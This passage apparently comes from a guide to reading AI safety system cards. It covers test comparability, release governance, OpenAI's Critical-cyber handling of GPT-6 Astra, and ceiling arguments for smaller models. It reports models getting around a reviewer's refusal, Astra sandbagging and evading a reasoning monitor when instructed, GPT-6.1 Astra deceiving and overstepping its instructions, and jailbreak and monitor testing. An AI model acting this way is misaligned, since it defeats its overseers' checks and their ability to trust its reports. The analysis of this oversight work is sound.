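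GPT-5.4's score fell partly because OpenAI had started adjusting scores for the length of replies, but this accounts for less than 2 points. The rest of the fall came from changes in the replies themselves, which averaged 3,311 characters in March and 2,275 in July. OpenAI warns that it uses the latest versions of older models when it retests them, so "GPT-5.4" in one card may not be quite the same model as "GPT-5.4" in another.

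Tests can change even within a card. In the main text of the Astra card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs. An appendix added 19 days later gives 7.3% for Sol and 4.3% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, using a test that OpenAI describes only as slightly updated. Luna looks noticeably better behaved than Sol on this version of the test, but about the same if its 4.3% is compared with the 5% in the main text.

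Developers also replace tests that have become saturated. GPT-5.1 Thinking resisted 64.9% of the attacks in an OpenAI prompt injection test called Connectors, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both resisted 100.0%. OpenAI retired that test with Astra, along with a companion test on search and function-calling, saying that recent models had saturated both. But GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 91.0% on the companion test, so there was room for improvement, and readers can't see whether Astra did better.

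A saturated test can still be informative if the model fails it. A high score is harder to interpret, especially when it suggests danger. In a test that simulates a propaganda campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a harmful manipulation threshold. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. That reading is defensible, but whether the model reached the threshold remains unknown until someone builds a better test.

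Even the category labels can change between releases. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged its harassment category into hate and renamed its violence category gore. The safest comparison is between columns of the same table, in the latest version of the card. In Anthropic's reports, figures for competitors' models need extra care because they generally come from the other developer's published results or public leaderboards, where the test conditions may differ.

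### Corrections after publication

The entries in a card's change log vary a lot in importance. Some correct a number, as when OpenAI fixed Astra's HealthBench scores, and others correct the conditions under which a result was obtained. Anthropic first stated that Claude Fable 5 did best on a simulated business task at maximum effort, then changed this to high effort two days later. The correction means that more effort did not always improve the model's performance on that task.

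Some entries change how the results should be interpreted but not the results themselves. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning that a test with no observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded or monitored, because the chart had caused confusion. Someone who saved the first version would have the same test scores but not the warning about their limits.

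Corrections can also weaken a statistical finding. Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance and kept a record of later changes. Before the final corrections, the simulation did better than the hard prompts in 8 of 9 categories, with a 0.6% probability that chance would produce an average result that strong. They then fixed a mistake that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were, after which the simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories and the probability rose to 4.7%. They had already seen the real outcomes by then, so they advise against treating the final figure as confirmation.

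## How do developers decide whether the results permit release?

After the tests, a developer has to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold and, if it has, whether the safeguards lower the risk enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sets out the process in roughly this order:

1. The model takes tests that stand in for a dangerous ability. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold.
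2. OpenAI combines the scores with other evidence, such as expert red-teaming and outside tests, and makes a "holistic judgment" about the threshold.
3. It estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.
4. If that risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model unless it can add safeguards that bring the risk down. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, and notes foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning might stop holding.

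### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence. It can recommend approving the release, testing further or strengthening the protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI announced in *Update on safety and security practices* that this committee would become independent, with Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter as chair, and that company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases.

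Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has traditionally given the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board. Google DeepMind's framework assigns the decision to internal governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council. If a model has reached a critical capability level, these bodies must approve a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before general release.

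Governments sometimes intervene too. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval for each customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

### Ruling an ability out

To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer can test for a skill that the ability requires. If the model lacks the skill, it presumably lacks the ability. OpenAI used this reasoning to conclude that GPT-6 Astra was below the Critical threshold in biology, since the model fell short on all four tests of predicting experimental results. Passing those tests wouldn't have shown that Astra had reached the threshold. To show that a model has an ability, a developer needs evidence from something closer to the real task, such as Astra's working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system.

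Ruling out an ability is risky when the score is near the threshold. In one of the four biology tests, the model must predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble their shells. Astra scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600, but better elicitation might close that gap.

The conclusion also depends on the model trying to do well on the tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate failures. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures. Astra did this on instruction, so the results aren't evidence that it held back in its real capability tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was holding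 back.

### When a developer can't rule it out

Often the evidence neither rules out an ability nor directly shows that the model has it. In such cases, OpenAI has treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold, as a precaution. Astra's High rating in biology is an example.

In December 2025, OpenAI was preparing as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on one hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

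The argument for precaution is that leaving a dangerous model unprotected could kill people, which is far worse than the harm from unnecessary safeguards. That harm is still real, because unnecessary safeguards delay releases and block legitimate work by people such as virologists and security researchers.

Once the safeguards are in place, the exact score matters much less. GPT-6 Sol narrowly missed the threshold on OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, but OpenAI treats it as High in biology anyway, so an extra correct answer wouldn't have changed its protections. Much of the uncertainty about refusals and saturated tests matters less for the same reason. Whether the safeguards work matters more at that point. Scores become important again as a model approaches the next capability threshold, where OpenAI would have to add stronger protections.

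One drawback is that the ratings become less informative. "High" can mean that OpenAI has good evidence of a dangerous ability or only that it couldn't rule one out, and readers have to check the supporting tests to find out which.

### The GPT-6 Astra decision

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until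 the right safeguards were ready.

OpenAI had to act before release because its two thresholds require safeguards at different stages. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, but one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

On August 18, OpenAI described the wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behavior) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%. When the monitors raised a top-priority alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

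OpenAI paused part of its AI development over safety for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It attributed the slowdown both to Astra's early results and to the Hugging Face incident, which involved a different model. It restarted the large training run on August 28.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In the same announcement, it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, with its strongest cyber abilities restricted.

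The confirmation changed little in practice, because OpenAI had been preparing for a Critical model since August 7. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have spent more than three weeks developing Astra without some of the controls its policy turned out to require.

### Were Astra's safeguards sufficient?

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its framework sets no numerical threshold. For cyberattacks, the company considered scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that causes billions of dollars in damage. It had to protect against both people misusing Astra and Astra doing harm on its own.

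OpenAI guards against misuse mainly by withholding Astra's full help with hacking from most users. With its default protections, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that a flaw can be used in an attack). With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. On simulated attacks like those companies commission to test their defenses, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI started Daybreak Blue with a small group of testers and planned to widen access later.

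Attackers will try to get around these restrictions, so OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks. Its automated search found new ones that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Their failure is more reassuring because they had better access than an ordinary attacker, including feedback on which safeguard layer had blocked them. However, real attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

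To stop Astra from causing harm on its own, OpenAI relies on the model's training and on a monitor that reads its reasoning and actions and can halt a task. The monitor runs while the model works, so some harm may occur before it intervenes. Astra's reasoning is also harder to get useful evidence from than Sol's. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, that monitor missed many of the successful attacks. A monitor that also read Astra's actions caught all of them, but those actions were blatant. I expect subtler misbehavior to be harder to catch.

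OpenAI bases much of its case for release on comparisons between Astra and Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. But Astra can also do more damage when a jailbreak works, so being more robust than Sol doesn't by itself make it safe enough. OpenAI's reviewers had a fuller internal report on the safeguards, but the company published only a summary because some details could help attackers. Outsiders can therefore see that the protections improved, but they can't fully check the conclusion that they are sufficient.

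### Other outcomes

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, through a program called Project Glasswing. It published a system card even though most readers couldn't use the model. Anthropic said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

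In June, Anthropic sold one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and passed requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a program for biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. The underlying model had the same abilities in every case, so Anthropic was mostly deciding which users could use them.

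To justify Fable's general release, Anthropic reported that its classifiers had stopped the model from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, though nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in that test. It also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

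Anthropic kept these safeguards broad because narrowing them first would have delayed the release. It later suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then restored it.

OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

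This case shows that a capability rating alone doesn't determine whether a model can be released. OpenAI counts good alignment among the protections that a model with Critical cyber capability needs. A new model could therefore have the same rating as its predecessor and still be unfit for release because it is less trustworthy.

### Should developers judge their own models?

The main criticism of this process is that its standards are vague and the company applying them has a stake in the result. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack refers to "many" hardened systems but gives no number. OpenAI also chooses the tests and sets the thresholds, including those for the new biology tests it gave Astra. A developer could set a threshold just above its model's score to get the result it wanted, and outsiders would have trouble proving it.

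The developers reply that no available test measures the danger directly, so experts have to weigh the evidence. OpenAI notes in its governance framework that some tests can help rule out an ability but can't establish that a model has it. A mechanical rule could also go wrong with scores like Astra's. Refusals lowered its score on the tacit knowledge test, and prior exposure to the flaws may have raised its score on ExploitBench.

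This is a good argument for using judgment, but not for giving the developer the final say. OpenAI has made some decisions against its commercial interest, including delaying one Astra model and canceling another. These are evidence of good faith, but they don't remove the conflict of interest, which will be strongest when a rival is about to release a better model.

On September 28, the day OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to become as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but regards that as a long-term aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. A written case would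 make weak steps in a developer's reasoning easier to find, but it wouldn't resolve the conflict of interest if the same company wrote and approved it.

### Commitments to pause

A threshold also constrains a developer less if the developer can continue without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

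The argument has some force, because a pause at one company does little to reduce the risk from its competitors' models. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. A commitment to pause is also most useful when pausing would hurt the company, which is when the company will be most tempted to reconsider.

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview two months after the change, so it can show restraint without a binding promise. However, the old commitment was meant to stop Anthropic from training a stronger model, while this decision only limited who could use a finished one.

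## How does one model's report serve as the baseline for a smaller one?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its GPT-6 family, on September 22, 2026, it added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card instead of writing a new card. For everyday behavior, OpenAI mostly compares Luna with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, to find out whether the new model is better or worse. For the most severe biological risks, it compares Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model it had already tested, and concludes that Luna doesn't need all the same tests.

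Evaluators can use an earlier model's results to measure change or to set an upper limit on the risk of a weaker new model. A model much like the new one is best for measuring change, because a difference in scores is then easy to interpret. The best model for limiting risk is clearly more capable than the new one and still acceptably safe, so one model rarely suits both purposes.

### Measuring change

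OpenAI's comparison of the two Lunas shows both gains and losses:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted, off-limits target | 19.7% | 0% |
| Safety score, severe biology prompts | 0.946 | 0.985 |
| Harmless biology prompts not refused | 0.989 | 0.958 |
| Safety score, cybersecurity chats | 0.986 | 0.951 |
| HealthBench, version for clinicians | 55.7 | 60.8 |
| HealthBench | 55.8 | 54.5 |

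The new Luna is safer on severe biology prompts but refuses more harmless biology prompts (4.2%, up from 1.1%). Its score on cybersecurity chats fell slightly, but if each reply either passes or fails, the share of unsafe replies more than tripled, from 1.4% to 4.9%. OpenAI calls this a modest regression and notes that the model's refusals are only one layer of protection. The lower HealthBench score coincides with answers that are about 35% shorter.

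A baseline shows whether a new model is better or worse than its predecessor, but a model can improve and still be unsafe. A baseline also doesn't save the developer any work, because the developer must run every test on the new model to make the comparison. Those results then become the baseline for the next release. OpenAI described its GPT-5.1 addendum as an update to the baseline figures in the GPT-5 card.

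### The ceiling argument

A ceiling does save work. The argument for using one has four premises:

1. The developer fully assessed the reference model and found its risk acceptable.
2. The new model is no more capable than the reference model in the relevant domain.
3. Nothing else about the new model raises the risk.
4. The new model has safeguards at least as strong as the reference model's.

If all four are true, the new model's risk in that domain is also acceptable, and the developer can skip the costly tests it ran on the reference model.

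The argument is easy to write down. Let *R* be the risk in one domain, which depends on the model's capability *c*, its safeguards *s* and everything else that matters, *x*. Assume that more capability never lowers the risk and stronger safeguards never raise it. If the new model's *c* is no higher, its *s* no weaker and its *x* no worse, then

*R*(new) ≤ *R*(reference) ≤ acceptable risk.

The logic is valid, so any error must come from a premise or from treating capability as a single number. For example, a model could be worse at biology overall but better at the one skill an attacker lacks.

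Price is part of *x*, and smaller models are usually cheaper. Suppose a flagship model builds a working exploit in 10% of attempts, and a smaller model at a tenth of the price does so in 5%. An attacker can make ten attempts with the smaller model for the price of one with the flagship. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 40%, compared with 10% for the single flagship attempt. The smaller model is therefore more dangerous in the hands of an attacker on a budget, even though it is less capable.

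Developers often use a shorter version of the argument that considers only capability. If the reference model fell short of a threshold and the new model is no more capable, the new model falls short too. GPT-6 Astra can't be used this way for OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, because Astra meets that threshold and a weaker model might too. It could be used for the Critical threshold in biology, which it doesn't meet.

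The argument's main advantage is that it saves work. Anthropic may leave out labor-intensive evaluations such as uplift trials for models that don't push the capability frontier, because it thinks the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is sensible, since specialists have limited time and will probably learn more from the strongest model. But the developer then has to establish that the new model is weaker with tests that take less work, which are less realistic than the ones it skips.

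### GPT-6 Luna in biology

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the four question sets that it uses for the High threshold in biology:

| Test | High threshold | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | 31% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 80% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

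Luna passed two tests and failed two. It beat the TroubleshootingBench threshold by only about 2 points, and the test's margin of error is nearly 8. OpenAI still treats Luna as High, the same rating it gave GPT-5.6 Luna.

OpenAI uses the ceiling argument for the Critical threshold. It says Luna didn't need the Critical tests because it scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four question sets. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself fallen short on all four Critical tests, in which a model predicts the results of unpublished experiments. GPT-6 Sol took these tests and fell short too:

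| What the model predicts | Critical threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of gene-therapy virus shells | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.534 |
| Function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.273 |
| Entry of a coronavirus into cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.463 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.9 |

This reasoning has a gap because Luna trailed GPT-5.6 Sol at troubleshooting laboratory work, whereas the Critical tests measure prediction, and a model could be worse at one and better at the other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, observed that OpenAI's November results were slightly worse on the High tests but slightly better overall on the Critical ones.

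Luna's scores may also understate its ability. OpenAI notes that Luna may be more likely to refuse requests in general, including legitimate ones. For Astra, OpenAI gave an upper bound that counts refusals as correct, but it gives none for Luna.

Scoring lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests is only modest evidence that a model is less capable. If the tests were independent, an equally capable model would score lower on all four about one time in 16. Large gaps would be more convincing, but OpenAI's appendix table of these results lists only the two GPT-6 models, so readers have to look elsewhere for GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

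OpenAI's conclusion is still very likely correct, because GPT-5.6 Sol missed most of the Critical thresholds by a wide margin. To pass the human protein test, Luna would have to double GPT-5.6 Sol's score. GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to the threshold on the virus shell test, but three models stronger than Luna (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and Astra) scored between 0.528 and 0.534 on it. It would still have been better to run the tests on Luna, since they don't need human participants and OpenAI was already running them on GPT-6 Sol for the same appendix.

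Luna's training offers limited reassurance that nothing else about the model raises the risk. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained both models with methods similar to those it used for Astra. But the ceiling for Luna is GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, and a resemblance to Astra is little evidence of how Luna differs from GPT-5.6 Sol.

### GPT-6 Luna in cybersecurity

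The case for Luna is stronger in cybersecurity because OpenAI tested it directly. The table combines results from OpenAI's appendix with GPT-5.6 Sol's two ExploitBench scores, which come from Astra's launch announcement:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws only | 5.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws in browser engines) | 79.1% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
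| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 22.1% | 11.6% |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

Luna scored about half as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, or lower, on every test except Sandbox Bench, where they tied. GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold, so this is good evidence that Luna is too. The tests measure the relevant ability, and the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI found GPT-6 Sol comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol, with no clear improvement. However, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its higher scores on SEC-Bench Pro and ExploitGym by using more tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). When both models used a similar number of tokens on ExploitGym, GPT-6 Sol did better. On this test, GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore the stronger model for an attacker with plenty of money, but GPT-6 Sol may be stronger for one on a tight budget. A developer that calls a new model no more capable than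 an older one should say whether it is comparing their highest scores or their scores at similar token use.

For AI research, OpenAI reports two kinds of test for Sol and Luna, compared with five for Astra. Both models scored slightly below their predecessors at debugging research problems. Sol also scored below its predecessor at programming OpenAI's chips, while Luna scored about the same as its own predecessor. OpenAI left Luna out of its tests of whether a model can control its written reasoning, as it had done in earlier cards.

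### Carrying over the safeguards

OpenAI reused the GPT-5.6 safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The GPT-5.6 card describes those safeguards as tailored to each model's capabilities. GPT-6 Luna's capability ceiling is GPT-5.6 Sol, but its safeguards appear to come from GPT-5.6 Luna, and the safeguards for the two GPT-5.6 models may not be equally strong.

One layer consists of activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity and pause a reply if it seems about to turn harmful. OpenAI says it first deployed this system for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and doesn't mention Luna. If GPT-6 Luna lacks this layer, it has weaker protection than the model that serves as its ceiling. That could be reasonable for a less capable model, but OpenAI would need to argue that the lower capability makes up for the weaker protection, which it doesn't do in the appendix.

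Developers also have to adapt and retest a safeguard when they reuse it on another model. Patterns of internal activity differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune the activation classifiers separately for each one. Nor can a developer assume that a new model will refuse what the old one refused. When SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the outer classifiers switched off, the model rarely refused requests about evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards also refused throughout, so the outer layers would have blocked the requests that the early variant didn't refuse.

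A smaller model can also inherit weaknesses in the original safeguards. With its safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers refused more than 90%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Without OpenAI's API safeguards, Sol occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers. Luna does better than Sol in OpenAI's test of severe biology prompts, but that test covers only the model's own replies. An outside test of Luna with its full safeguards would be more useful here than another comparison with Sol.

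### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic applied the ceiling argument to a much closer pair of models when it judged Claude Opus 5 no more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and gave it only automated biology tests. On several of those tests, however, Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5. These are the comparisons that Anthropic reports:

| Test | Opus 5 compared with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Higher, 0.59 against 0.56 |
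| DNA synthesis screening evasion | Neither reached the lower level of concern |
| RNA task | Comparable at design, higher at prediction |
| RNA task with eight earlier attempts to learn from | Slightly lower on all but one measure |
| Predicting the assembly of virus shells | Equal or higher in every condition |

In the RNA task, the model receives measurements for a set of sequences, predicts the values of others and designs new ones. Anthropic ran each model eight times. One of Opus 5's runs beat the best of 57 skilled human participants at predicting the properties of the top sequences.

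These scores don't show that Opus 5 is less capable than Mythos 5, so Anthropic relies on additional evidence. It had AI models plan a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design project without help. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would attach to a protein that helps regulate muscle but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 had one run and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two runs at different effort settings. In one, it delivered 17 unranked designs after dropping the requirement that they not attach to the similar protein. In the other, it delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. Anthropic says Opus 5 got stuck verifying its own work.

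Three runs are too few to show which model is stronger. If the models were equally good and exactly one run succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was Mythos 5's. Further training may also have reduced the problem before Opus 5's release. More importantly, a user might be able to fix this kind of failure by telling the model to stop checking and move on. For a ceiling argument, Anthropic needs to know the most that Opus 5 can do, and an unassisted run with excessive checking doesn't establish that.

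The protein project still deserves some weight because it resembles real research more closely than the benchmarks do. Its result also fits the version of the RNA task where models could learn from earlier attempts, in which Opus 5 fell slightly behind Mythos 5 on most measures. That comparison used eight runs per model and gave them much more time, so it is probably better evidence than the protein project that Opus 5 is weaker at long tasks.

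Opus 5 is therefore probably a little weaker than Mythos 5 at long, open-ended biology projects and about equal at short, well-defined ones. The long projects matter more for CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons. But the threshold concerns a team using the model, and a team could interrupt the loops that Opus 5 got stuck in when working alone. A trial with human participants would have tested this directly. Anthropic skipped such trials and so gave up one of the best ways to check its judgment that Opus 5 is no more capable than Mythos 5.

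The safeguards don't match exactly either. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections (the stricter of the two sets it has used for released models) as the older Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, at first passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so Opus 5 may answer some questions that Fable 5 would not have. The comparison with Mythos 5 can't justify that difference, so Anthropic needs other reasons to think the Opus 4.8 protections are enough for Opus 5.

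Anthropic's alignment argument covers the premises more fully. Anthropic had already rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low. It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning tendencies, and that its ability to act covertly gave no reason to be less confident. It therefore rated Opus 5's risk as very low too. By then, Anthropic had tested Opus 5's behavior extensively, which gave it direct evidence that nothing else about the model raised the risk.

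### Comparisons with weaker models

A developer can also use a weaker model's classification as the minimum for a stronger model. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 meets CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. But Opus 5 is broadly more capable than models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had already treated as having CB-1 capabilities, so Anthropic treated Opus 5 the same way.

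Floor arguments are safer than ceiling arguments. If Anthropic is wrong about Sonnet 4.6, Opus 5 has more protection than it needs, whereas a mistake about Mythos 5 may leave Opus 5 with too little.

Neither argument works when a developer wants to give a smaller model lighter protection than a larger one. In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under the ASL-2 standard, which is less strict than the ASL-3 standard it applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Showing that Haiku 4.5 was weaker than Sonnet 4.5 couldn't justify the lighter standard, because a weaker model can still be dangerous enough to need ASL-3. Anthropic had to rely on Haiku 4.5's own results, which it said showed only limited risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

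The ceiling argument is easiest to make when the smaller model scores far below the larger one. On the virology questions with images, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.45, well below Mythos 5's 0.56. If the other biology tests showed a similar gap, Anthropic could treat Mythos 5 as a ceiling for Sonnet 5 without further evidence such as the protein project.

### Addenda for other models

OpenAI publishes addenda for cheaper models, specialized models and updates, and the ceiling argument suits some of these better than others. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast and inexpensive model. The addendum has separate sections on harmful requests, users under 18, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, factual errors and alignment, so readers don't have to infer Terra's everyday behavior from Astra's.

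Price is also a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that Terra performs on par with Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer tasks, at a tenth of Astra's price per token. This doesn't mean Terra can match Astra at hacking, but OpenAI needs cybersecurity results to support a claim that Terra is less capable in that area. Because Astra is over the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs to show that Terra is below it.

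Specialized models need the most caution, since a model built for one field may beat a generally stronger model in that field. OpenAI seems to recognize this, as its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-science research, includes all four of the Critical biology tests that were skipped for Luna.

A ceiling applies only to the version that the developer compared. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna 15 days after their release, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has new sections on harmful requests, jailbreaks, health and alignment. The September finding that Luna was weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't automatically apply to the October version.

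Google DeepMind sells cheaper Flash models alongside its Pro models, and has published a separate frontier safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. If a Flash model card refers to a Pro model's report instead of giving new results on severe risks, it relies on the ceiling argument. Readers should then look for scores showing that the Flash model is weaker in each risk domain, because a lower average on general benchmarks isn't enough.

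### The EU's version of the argument

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes the ceiling argument a formal rule. Developers can sign the Code to help show they comply with the AI Act. An appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter defines a "safe reference model" and a "similarly safe or safer" model. Both definitions apply to one severe risk at a time, so a model could be a valid reference for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

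A model released under the Code can be a safe reference model only if it has gone through the full risk assessment and mitigation process. The developer must have judged its risk acceptable and sent a report on it to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think the risk unacceptable. Under the Code, developers are presumed to know enough about their own models, so a sibling model is the natural choice.

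A new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

- After analyzing how the harm could come about, the developer doesn't foresee a materially different scenario for the new model.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer may disregard negligible differences and small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
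- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that would foreseeably raise the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it has risen.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error. If the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk.

These conditions closely match the four premises, but the Code sets a stricter standard of evidence than either company's card uses. Luna would probably meet the benchmark condition in biology, since it scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four question sets. OpenAI would still have to explain any difference in safeguards and show that the score gaps were large enough to leave a margin.

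Using Mythos 5's report as the baseline for Opus 5 would be harder, because Opus 5 scored higher on some of the biology tests. Anthropic would have to argue that those gains were too small to materially raise the risk. The protein-design runs could support that argument, but they wouldn't offset the higher scores, because each benchmark counts separately under the Code. The safety margin would also have to cover a lot of uncertainty, since there were only three runs and one of the models was an early snapshot.

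If a model loses its status as a reference model because it turns out to be less safe than the developer thought, the Code requires the developer either to find another reference model that can safely serve as the baseline for the new one, or to go back and do the work it skipped.

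## When does a comparison within a model family mislead?

Models in the same family can behave quite differently, and the cheaper one is sometimes more capable. Developers also tend to test and protect their cheaper models less. The ceiling argument can therefore mislead, because it depends on a smaller model having less ability than a larger one and otherwise the same risks.

### Weaker models can behave worse

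OpenAI ran several of the same behavior tests on all three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the cheapest.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
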